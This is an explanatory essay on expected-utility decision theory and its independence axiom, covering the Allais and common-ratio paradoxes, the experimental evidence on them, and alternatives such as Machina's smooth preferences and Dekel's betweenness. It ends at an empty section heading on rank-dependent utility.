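# Alternatives to Expected-Utility Decision Theory and the Independence Axiom

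## What is expected utility, and what does the independence axiom add to it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and ranks the options by their totals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (the choice of good means to one's ends), though it faces challenges over infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. The formula rests on a few assumptions about preferences. The independence axiom is the one that lets a ranking of gambles be represented by a probability-weighted average of utilities, and the dispute over risk aversion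 is largely about that axiom.

Weighting outcomes by probability is older than the idea of utility. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to Blaise Pascal's 1654 letters to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Pascal proposed giving each player the average amount they could expect to win by playing on. But valuing every gamble by its average payoff gives implausible results. A game that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite average payoff, because each possible prize adds fifty cents to the average. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play it. A person down to their last dollar also has good reason not to trade it for an even chance of $2. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed averaging the satisfaction money brings instead of the money itself, because an extra dollar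 brings less satisfaction the more money one has. Bernoulli measured satisfaction by the logarithm of total wealth.

That did not explain where such numbers come from when the prizes are not money, or why an average is the right way to summarize a gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered both questions in 1944 by starting with the agent's preferences instead.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

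In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. If the agent minds regret or unfairness, the outcome has to include them. A lottery, or prospect, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome, and the prize of one lottery can be a ticket for another. Expected utility theory assumes that only the final probabilities count, so a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize is the same as a 25% chance of it.

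An agent may prefer one lottery to another or be indifferent between them; "at least as preferred" covers both. If a lottery L gives outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to find the numbers u. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

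### The four axioms

This way of measuring assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with four conditions on preferences.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This seems harmless when the lotteries are investment portfolios, but it is harder to accept when the choice is between teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to sixty. A thoughtful person may have no view at all about which is better, which is different from being indifferent.

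Transitivity requires that an agent who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. The drinker cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker therefore finds one lump at least as good as two, and two at least as good as three, but does not find one at least as good as three.

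Continuity requires that if lottery X is preferred to Y, and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. Many people object that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

Under the independence axiom, an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a chance p of X and otherwise Z to the same chance p of Y and otherwise Z, whatever Z is. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, imagines a ticket that gives either a trip to Freedonia or a trip to Sylvania, depending on a coin toss. A second ticket is identical except that the Freedonia trip comes with extra travel money. Anyone who likes money should prefer the second ticket,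 and the Sylvania trip doesn't affect this preference because both tickets offer the same chance of it.

In this example, the second ticket is at least as good however the coin lands, so even people who reject independence will choose it. But X and Y in the axiom can themselves be lotteries, say a safe $50 and a coin toss for $120, where neither is better in every case. Independence then requires anyone who prefers the safe $50 to the coin toss to also prefer a one-in-ten chance of $50 to a one-in-ten chance of the coin toss, with nothing otherwise. A cautious person might well prefer the $50 only when it is certain, and the Allais choices are based on this attraction to certainty.

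### Where the average comes from

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* gives a shorter proof that shows the role of each axiom.

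Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and call the best one B and the worst one W. A yardstick lottery gives B with some probability t and W otherwise. Independence implies that a yardstick with a higher t is better. Continuity then implies that every lottery L has exactly one yardstick that the agent finds equally good. Let U(L) be the probability of B in that yardstick. The agent prefers L to another lottery M exactly when U(L) is larger than U(M).

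So far U only puts lotteries in order. Completeness, transitivity and a slightly stronger form of continuity would be enough, without independence, for a continuous function that does as much, and such a function could bend in all sorts of ways. The decisive step is a substitution. Take a compound lottery that gives L with chance a and M otherwise. The agent is indifferent between L and its yardstick, so independence lets the yardstick take L's place inside the compound without changing its value. The same goes for M. Now the only prizes left are B and W, and the overall chance of B is a·U(L) + (1 − a)·U(M). Hence

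U(chance a of L, otherwise M) = a·U(L) + (1 − a)·U(M)

This is what it means for preference to be linear in the probabilities. Every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, so applying the equation repeatedly reduces U(L) to the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility.

If a traveller finds Bangkok exactly as attractive as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, independence requires that a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam be worth the same as a coin toss between that gamble and Amsterdam. The second coin toss amounts to a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so a traveller who accepts the axioms must prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff to the coin toss for Bangkok. Someone who rejects independence can refuse the substitution, because they may find Bangkok and the gamble equally attractive on their own but not as parts of a larger gamble.

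### The probability triangle

A right-angled triangle can show the same reasoning for three outcomes. Each point in the triangle is a lottery. The horizontal axis is the probability of the middle outcome (Bangkok), the vertical axis is the probability of the best one (Cardiff), and the remaining probability is that of the worst (Amsterdam). The right-angled corner is therefore Amsterdam for sure, the right-hand corner is Bangkok for sure, and the top corner is Cardiff for sure. An indifference curve joins all the lotteries that the agent finds equally good.

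Independence makes these curves straight. If the agent is indifferent between two points P and Q, then any mixture of P and Q is exactly as good as the same mixture of Q with itself, which is just Q. All the mixtures of P and Q lie on the line segment between them, so the whole segment belongs to one indifference curve. For the traveller, one such segment runs from the point where Bangkok is certain to the point at height 3/4 on the vertical axis.

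Independence also makes the curves parallel. Mixing both ends of that segment half and half with Amsterdam moves each end halfway towards the right-angled corner. The new ends are a 1/2 chance of Bangkok and a 3/8 chance of Cardiff. Because the agent was indifferent between the old ends, independence requires indifference between the new ones. The new segment has the same slope as the old one, falling 3/4 for each step of 1 to the right, and that 3/4 is again the utility of Bangkok. An agent whose curves bend inside the triangle or differ in slope violates independence.

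### Three strengths of the axiom

The independence axiom has several versions that differ in strength. Gustafsson separates them because an argument for a weak version does not automatically support expected utility. In each version, X, Y and Z are any lotteries and p is any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The "X-mixture" gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, and the "Y-mixture" gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise.

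| Version | Condition | Strong enough for the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak strict-preference | If the agent prefers X to Y, the agent does not prefer the Y-mixture to the X-mixture | No |
| Strong strict-preference | If the agent prefers X to Y, the agent prefers the X-mixture to the Y-mixture | Yes |
| Biconditional weak-preference | X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if the X-mixture is at least as preferred as the Y-mixture | Yes |

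Under the weak version, someone who prefers X to Y may become indifferent once both are mixed with Z, but may not come to prefer the mixture containing Y. The strong strict-preference version rules out indifference as well. The standard proof needs this strict version, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. Together, these four axioms also imply the biconditional version, because preferences that follow expected utility satisfy it.

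Gustafsson shows that the weak version of independence, which forbids only reversals of preference, does not guarantee expected utility. In his counterexample, outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling", and a lottery's value is its probability of a good outcome minus its probability of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. These preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two lotteries with a third never reverses the preference between them. But mixing can erase a preference. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, yet if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures have value zero. An expected-utility maximizer would still prefer the first mixture. The theory is implausible as a guide to choice, but it shows that a defender of expected utility has to rule out more than reversals.

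### Savage's version for acts and states

Most decisions, unlike lotteries, don't come with stated probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit, for example, has some weather statistics but also relies heavily on judgment. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers such cases by replacing lotteries with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. In an example that Buchak repeats, the act of breaking a sixth egg into an omelette yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten.

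Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts have the same result should not affect the choice between them.

| | The flight runs | The airline cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Cover 1 | Lounge pass | £200 |
| Cover 2 | Free suitcase | £200 |
| Cover 3 | Lounge pass | £500 |
| Cover 4 | Free suitcase | £500 |

Under the principle, a passenger who prefers cover 1 to cover 2 must also prefer cover 3 to cover 4. Both covers in each pair pay the same for a cancellation, so only the lounge pass and the suitcase can matter. The passenger does not need to know how likely a cancellation is.

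Savage derived both a probability function and a utility function from this principle and several others. The probabilities come from preferences between bets. If someone would rather bet on heads than on tails for a prize that is worth the same to them either way, they think heads is more likely.

### What the utility numbers mean

Bangkok's utility of 3/4 means only that the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a particular gamble. The theorem does not show that u measures how good each outcome would feel. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so if Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4 and every choice stays the same. Taking the square root of every utility, however, keeps the order of the sure outcomes but changes some choices among lotteries. The utilities also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers with identical preferences get identical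 utilities, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

As a result, the theory can represent caution only through the utility function u. Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Risk*, considers a person who prefers £100 for sure to a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble is worth £200 on average. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000 explain the choice, since the gamble's expected utility is then only 0.8. Economists call such a person risk averse and model the aversion as a declining value of extra money. Schwarz finds this strange, with good reason. The curve of u has to represent both how much a person values extra money and how they feel about uncertainty, and these can vary separately. A person might value every pound as much as the last and still dislike uncertainty, while another might get little from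 extra money and enjoy taking risks.

How much this matters depends on what one takes utility to be. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that their scale had any normative significance. Buchak distinguishes philosophers who define utility by preferences from those who think preferences merely reveal it. If preferences define utility, there is no prior quantity for u to measure, and "maximize expected utility" means only "have preferences that fit the axioms". If they merely reveal it, strength of desire is a real quantity that exists before any gamble, and the claim that a rational agent must average it needs an argument.

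### Three questions about a decision

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences among lotteries that are already given. A person who has to act must also settle two matters that the axioms don't address, and discussions of "alternatives to expected utility" often conflate all three.

An evaluation rule determines how to score a lottery. Expected utility is one such rule. Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, which weights each gain in utility by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. The independence axiom constrains only evaluation rules.

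An action's expected utility depends on a supposition rule, which determines the lottery, or probabilities over outcomes, that belongs to the action. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, writes the expected utility of an act A as the sum of P_A(o)·U(o) over the outcomes o, where P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. Theories differ on how to make this supposition. For example, if a man tends to pick up his umbrella when he has half-noticed dark clouds, learning that he has picked it up is evidence of rain, but picking it up doesn't affect the weather. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one does it, so it assigns rain a higher probability under "I take the umbrella". Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would bring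 about, so the probability of rain doesn't change. The two theories can recommend different actions in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the prizes accordingly. Functional decision theory instead supposes that the agent's decision procedure has a different output wherever it is run or predicted.

These theories can all keep the averaging used in expected utility. Buchak observes that evidential and causal decision theory both multiply probabilities by utilities and add the products, and credits James Joyce with a single 1999 representation theorem that covers both. Functional decision theory, in its usual form, also keeps this sum.

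Agents can also differ in how they relate earlier and later choices. A naive agent decides afresh at each point without foreseeing its own changes of mind. A sophisticated agent foresees its later choices and plans around them, and a resolute agent carries out the plan it made earlier. An updateless agent chooses a policy that specifies what to do after every possible observation, and it makes this choice as if it had not yet observed anything. Updateless decision theory is named after this approach, and its usual version also scores policies by expected utility.

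The independence axiom constrains only how an agent ranks lotteries at a single moment. MIT OpenCourseWare, however, presents it as an axiom of "dynamic consistency". Suppose an agent must choose between X and Y as the prize if a coin lands heads, and will get Z if it lands tails. If the agent chooses X before the toss, it would not switch to Y after seeing heads. This reading requires the further premise that, once Z is ruled out, the agent compares X with Y as though Z had never been possible. That premise is an instance of separability, which means choosing at each point only by what can still happen from there, and a resolute agent rejects it. Any argument that an agent will lose money by violating independence also needs assumptions about how the agent chooses later on. An example is a money pump, in which the agent buys back something it could have kept for free.

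## Which reasonable-looking choices break independence?

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of gambles from which many sensible people seem to choose in a way that breaks independence. The table shows each gamble as a draw from a hundred tickets, with prizes in dollars (Allais used francs).

| | 1% (1 ticket) | 10% (10 tickets) | 89% (89 tickets) |
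|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| C | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5M | $0 |

People choose between A and B and, separately, between C and D. Many take A, the sure million, because B carries a 1% risk of leaving with nothing. Between C and D the risk of getting nothing is high either way, 89% against 90%, so many take D for its larger prize. No utilities fit both choices:

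A over B: u($1M) > 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M), so 0.11u($1M) > 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M)

D over C: 0.90u($0) + 0.10u($5M) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0), so 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M) > 0.11u($1M)

The two conclusions contradict each other, however much or little the agent values money.

A and B pay the same in the 89% column, and so do C and D. Without that column, the two choices are identical, so the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. In the independence axiom, X is a sure million, Y is a 10/11 chance of $5M, p is 11%, and Z is $1M in one pair and $0 in the other. Economists call violations of this kind the common-consequence effect, because changing the shared result changes the choice. In the probability triangle, the lines from A to B and from C to D are parallel and equally long, so anyone with straight, parallel indifference curves must prefer the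 same end of both.

### The common-ratio choices

Allais's paper also contained a simpler kind of case. Suppose someone can have $1M for sure or a half chance of $3M. Later they can have a two-thirds chance of $1M or a one-third chance of $3M. A cautious person may well take the sure million, but then go for the $3M once neither option is safe. The zero of the utility scale is arbitrary, so let u($0) = 0:

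$1M for sure over a half chance of $3M: u($1M) > ½u($3M)

A one-third chance of $3M over a two-thirds chance of $1M: ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), so ½u($3M) > u($1M)

Again the conclusions contradict each other. The later pair adds an initial one-third chance of getting nothing to each option in the earlier pair. This reduces both chances of winning by the same factor, which gives the common-ratio effect its name.

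Everyday caution about small bets can also conflict with expected-utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. An expected-utility maximizer who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. For this person, the value of an extra dollar falls by a fixed fraction with every few hundred dollars of added wealth, and the fall compounds until further millions add almost nothing. Someone who refuses the small bet at every level of wealth but would risk $1,000 for an even chance of a million therefore has preferences that no utility function over total wealth can represent.

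### The parent's coin

A parent has one indivisible gift and two children, and would be equally happy for either child to have it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond raised the underlying fairness problem in 1967, and Mark Machina later told it as a story about a parent.

The expected utility of the toss is the average of u(the older child gets the gift) and u(the younger child gets the gift). An average is never larger than both of the numbers averaged, so expected utility cannot rank the toss above both ways of giving the gift outright. Independence also directly rules out preferring the toss. Since the parent is indifferent about which child gets the gift, independence implies that replacing the older child with the younger in the toss doesn't change its value. The toss then gives the gift to the younger child either way, so it is worth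 the same as giving that child the gift outright.

The person who takes Allais's sure million is avoiding uncertainty, but the parent prefers it, because a toss gives each child an equal chance. Independence therefore conflicts with a concern for fairness as well as with caution. (Ellsberg's urn, where some of the probabilities are unknown, provides another kind of violation.)

### How often people choose this way

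The way the gambles are presented strongly affects the Allais choices. In an experiment that John Conlisk published in 1989, 236 people chose between gambles like those in the table, with hypothetical prizes in the millions. About 44% chose A and D, 7% chose the reverse pattern of B and C, and the rest chose consistently with expected utility. Another 212 people saw the same gambles presented as a three-step process. Only 11% chose A and D, while 17% chose B and C. In a pilot with 49 people and a real top prize worth $44 in 2010 dollars, 90% chose consistently with expected utility.

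Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies. The Allais pattern clearly outnumbered its reverse in 38, neither predominated in 27, and the reverse predominated in 16. The Allais pattern is more likely when the prizes are large and imaginary and when the middle prize is close to the top one. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that showing the gambles as plain lists of probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, makes the pattern about 13 percentage points more likely.

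The pattern of violations also depends on how the tickets move. Going from A to B moves eleven tickets from the prize of a million, ten to the best prize and one to the worst. In experiments with a more even split, the reverse pattern is often more common. In one, with 155 people, 56% made the reverse choices and only 3% the Allais choices. The reverse pattern also breaks independence, so these results cast more doubt on Allais's account of how people violate the axiom than on the claim that they violate it. However, some of the violations in both directions must be careless errors.

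The common-ratio effect looks sturdier. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that 80% of people preferred $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) covers 143 experimental designs with 14,909 pairs of choices. The standard effect appeared in 85 designs, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. The effect is stronger the more the experimenter scales down the chances of winning.

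Error could produce this result even if everyone's underlying preferences satisfied independence. Suppose people slightly prefer the sure option but sometimes pick the risky one by mistake. Scaling down both chances of winning also scales down the difference in expected utility, so the same amount of error leads to more mistakes. More people will then switch from the safer option to the riskier one than the other way round.

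McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this by asking 900 online participants for valuations. For the example above, they would ask what sure sum is as good as a half chance of $3M, and what sum, received with a two-thirds chance, is as good as a one-third chance of $3M. Independence requires the same answer to both questions. The valuations showed no systematic common-ratio preference.

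Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They prove that, under common models of error, comparing average valuations gives biased results unless people are exactly risk neutral. They propose counting a common-ratio effect only when a majority chooses the sure option in the original pair and a majority chooses the riskier option in the scaled-down pair. Errors that are equally likely in either direction can shrink a majority toward fifty-fifty but cannot reverse it. By this standard, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In the experiments of McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%.

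The choice of gambles explains much of the gap. Earlier experimenters usually picked options with similar average payoffs, where a small change can reverse people's choices, while McGranaghan's team covered a wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent who follows prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities and so break independence. The agent showed the effect for only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. A few consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that someone respects the axiom.

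The majority test is not foolproof either. If two-thirds of people prefer the safe option but choose at random in the scaled-down pair, while the other third always takes the risk, both majorities appear even though no one's preferences violate independence. But this requires the first group to err half the time on the scaled-down pair and never on the original pair. The most likely explanation is that the effect is real but limited to gambles that are close in value.

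It is less clear what people are responding to. Allais emphasized certainty, but Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) found experimental evidence that people are averse to receiving nothing, and little or no evidence that they are specially attracted to certainty. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, measured both effects across many gambles and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains.

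### Do people think these choices are mistakes?

Breaking independence could be a mistake even if everyone did it, just as a common arithmetic error is still an error. Savage was at first drawn to A and D. He then arranged the gambles by ticket number, as in the table above, and saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice. He switched from D to C and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais, however, thought that careful people could stand by A and D.

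In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people agree with Savage. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted their choices made according to various rules or preferred to choose themselves. The participants then chose among lotteries designed to provoke violations. Whenever someone broke a rule they had endorsed, they saw the rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

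Most participants (83%) wanted the independence rule to determine their choices, and only 14% wanted an opposite rule, under which preferring X to Y means preferring the mixture that contains Y. But 75% of those who endorsed independence then broke it. The table shows how people responded to their violations, including those in an online follow-up with 500 participants.

| Response | All six axioms, laboratory | Independence, laboratory | Independence, online | Opposite rule, online |
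|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices | 47% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 47% | 40% | 41% |
| Other changes | 3% | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from the combined results that many violations are mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak in the case of independence. The most common response was to leave the conflict unresolved, and online participants revised their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its opposite. They may have been following whichever rule they had selected. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and found no evidence that people see violations of independence as mistakes. They did find such evidence for transitivity, and for the rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. They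 suggest that rules about mixtures may be too complex for people to notice when they have broken them. If so, the unresolved conflicts do not show that people agree with Allais.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the absurd opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look good by comparison, and let people revisit all their choices. They tested four axioms, including branch independence, which the Allais choices break. Under this axiom, replacing a payoff that both options share with another shared payoff should not change a choice. About 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and ended up rejecting the axiom. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for branch independence alone. A defender of independence therefore can't assume that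 everyone would accept it after some thought, and needs an argument that those who reject it are wrong.

### Were the outcomes misdescribed?

Another defence accepts the Allais choices as rational but denies that they break independence. Someone who turned down a sure million and got nothing may feel much worse than someone who lost a long shot. If so, the 1% cell for B should read "$0 and regret", while the one for D should still read "$0". The two inequalities become

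0.11u($1M) > 0.01u($0 and regret) + 0.10u($5M)

0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M) > 0.11u($1M)

and these are compatible. Let the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M be 0, 1 and 1.2. Both inequalities then hold if the utility of "$0 and regret" is below −1. In that case the regret has to be a greater loss than the million would have been a gain. If $5M is worth only 1.11, so that C and D are nearly tied, anything below −0.1 is enough.

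The same move works for the parent, whose outcomes become "the child gets the gift by a fair toss" and "the child gets the gift because the parent picked them". This seems natural, since being passed over matters to a child. Regret is less straightforward. In the Allais table, someone who chooses D and draws the 1% ticket also gets nothing where the other option would have paid a million. If regret depends only on what the other option would have paid, it is the same in both pairs and can't explain the switch. A defender has to appeal instead to the pain of having given up certainty, or of knowing exactly what one has lost.

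Critics such as James Dreier worry that redescription makes the theory trivial. If any difference can count as a difference in outcome, no choice can break independence or transitivity. For example, a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff can always claim that "Amsterdam when Cardiff was on offer" is a different outcome from "Amsterdam when Bangkok was on offer".

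The usual reply is to limit which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes are distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The colour of a losing ticket then makes no difference, but unfair treatment of a child can. Independence still rules out some choices under this limit, because someone who sees no relevant difference between the two ways of getting $0 but chooses A and D breaks it. However, we must judge which preferences are reasonable before we can apply the axiom, so it is no longer a purely formal test of consistency.

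Broome also noticed a technical problem with the standard axioms, which require preferences over every lottery that one can build from the outcomes. If "the older child gets the gift by a fair toss" is an outcome, the parent must rank a lottery that yields it for certain, yet a toss that one child is certain to win is not fair. To avoid this problem, Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson proposed a framework in 2017 that assigns values to propositions, including propositions about what would have happened otherwise, and does not require a ranking of every such combination. An agent can then maximize expected value and still make the Allais choices or toss the coin.

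In a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) explains that Buchak rejects redescription and gives up expected utility instead. For Buchak, what a chance of a prize adds to a gamble can depend on the rest of the gamble. Someone might feel no regret but still give extra weight to how badly things could go. Risk-weighted expected utility represents this attitude directly, while adding regret to the person's outcomes would misstate their reasons. Redescription can therefore reconcile independence with regret and fairness where people really care about them, but it does not show that caring about the overall spread of a gamble is irrational.

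### Are the preferences strong enough to matter?

Academian, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offered a different defence in 2010, arguing that such preferences are too weak to be worth any sacrifice in probability. To test this, suppose that tossing the parent's coin brings a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the gift. A parent who would skip the toss however small the risk uses the coin only to break ties. Expected utility still predicts all of this parent's choices except those between equally good options. But a parent who accepts some risk for the sake of a fair toss is sacrificing probability, so Academian's defence fails for that parent. Continuity implies that anyone who strictly prefers the toss would accept some such risk, so a parent who only breaks ties violates that axiom as well.

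The defence is harder to apply to the Allais choices. People who choose A and D make a substantial sacrifice, giving up a 10% chance of $5M to avoid a 1% chance of nothing, and then refuse the same trade when the other 89 tickets pay nothing. In Conlisk's main experiment, 44% of people chose A and D, but the prizes were hypothetical. In the pilot with small real prizes, only 4% did.

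## What replaces expected utility when independence is weakened?

Someone who makes the Allais choices after reflection, and would give up a real chance of a prize to keep them, needs a rule other than expected utility for evaluating gambles. Dropping independence does not provide one, because the remaining axioms restrict the function that scores gambles so little that nearly any pattern of choice would fit. Economists and philosophers have therefore restored part of independence, and their theories differ in which part they restore.

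### Smooth preferences

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, worried that if people systematically violate independence, a large body of economics that assumes expected utility may be wrong about them. His remedy, explained in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* (Machina 1985), is to assume only that the score is a smooth (differentiable) function of the probabilities.

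Any smooth curve looks nearly straight under enough magnification. In the same way, a smooth score is nearly linear in the probabilities as long as they change only slightly, and linearity in the probabilities is the mark of expected utility. An agent who starts from a lottery F therefore ranks small changes to it as an expected-utility maximizer would, using a "local utility function" U(x; F). For a lottery G close to F,

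V(G) − V(F) ≈ Σ (change in the probability of x) · U(x; F)

Under independence, one function serves at every F. Without it, the function can change from one lottery to the next.

One of the forms that Machina discusses adds a squared term to an expected utility. As an illustration with Allais's prizes, let

V = P($1M) + 1.15·P($5M) + ½q²

where q is the chance of winning anything at all. A scores 1.5, B 1.495, C 0.116 and D 0.12, which is the Allais pattern. The local utilities of $0, $1M and $5M are 0, 1 + q and 1.15 + q. Going from A to B, or from C to D, moves ten tickets from $1M to $5M and one ticket from $1M to nothing. The ten improvements are worth 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 in both cases. The one loss costs 1 + q, which is almost 2 for an agent who starts from A but only about 1.1 for one who starts from C.

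Much of expected-utility theory still holds after this change. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of wealth, and a better chance of reaching some. Machina proves that the agent always prefers the dominating lottery if and only if every local utility function rises with wealth. He also proves that the agent dislikes every change that spreads out the prizes without changing their average if and only if every local utility function is concave. To compare two distant lotteries, he moves from one to the other in small steps and adds up the local changes.

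Smoothness alone rules out very little. It even allows the parent to prefer tossing a coin, since a score of t(1 − t), where t is the older child's chance of the gift, is smooth and peaks at a fair toss. To get predictions, Machina adds "Hypothesis II", under which the local utility function becomes more concave as the lottery improves. People then become more cautious as their prospects get better. In the probability triangle, the indifference curves "fan out", getting steeper towards the better lotteries. In the example above, the curve falls by 0.93 for each step to the right at A and by 0.88 at C, while the lines from B to A and from D to C fall by 0.91.

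Hypothesis II also predicts the common-ratio effect. In the 1980s Machina thought the evidence had largely confirmed the hypothesis, but it has held up less well since. The reverse Allais pattern, choosing B and C, requires curves that fan in, and it predominated in some of the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues pooled. Smoothness alone doesn't predict either pattern, so it is compatible with both.

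### Betweenness

Chew Soo Hong and Eddie Dekel kept more of the independence axiom. Dekel's *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty* (1986) replaces independence with betweenness, which requires that if an agent prefers P to Q, every mixture of the two is worse than P and better than Q, and if the agent is indifferent between P and Q, every mixture is equally good. This amounts to requiring independence only when the third lottery, Z, is either P or Q.

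Indifference curves are still straight, because the earlier argument for straightness mixed only P and Q. The argument that they are parallel used a third lottery, so it no longer applies. Dekel's formula follows from this picture. Take one indifference line and pretend that all the others run parallel to it. The imaginary agent with those preferences maximizes expected utility, so we can read off a utility for each outcome. Doing this for every line gives a function u(x, v), where v labels the line. The score of a lottery is then the number v that solves

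Σ p(x)·u(x, v) = v

with the worst outcome always at 0 and the best always at 1. The score appears on both sides because the utilities that apply to a lottery depend on how good the lottery is.

Let the utility of $1M be 0.8 + 0.15v, so that a million is worth more, relative to the other prizes, to someone with better prospects. For gamble C, the equation is v = 0.11(0.8 + 0.15v), which gives v = 0.089. The same method gives 0.1 for D, 0.941 for A and 0.937 for B. The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C, so betweenness is compatible with the Allais paradox.

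Betweenness rules out any taste for or against randomizing itself. A parent who is indifferent about which child gets the gift must also be indifferent between choosing a child and tossing the coin. Dekel saw this as an advantage for game theory, because a player who finds two moves equally good but dislikes randomizing between them will not play a mixed strategy, and many games have no equilibrium without one. The quadratic score above violates betweenness because a mixture of two equally good lotteries with different values of q is worse than either. Betweenness does not imply smoothness either, since Dekel constructs preferences that satisfy it but have no differentiable score.

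*Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports widespread violations of betweenness in experiments, though they are less systematic when people see the mixture as a lottery in stages. It also fits three alternatives to expected utility, each with one extra parameter, to data from nine experiments. All three fit much better than expected utility. Two of them give up betweenness and weight probabilities nonlinearly.

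### Rank-dependent utility

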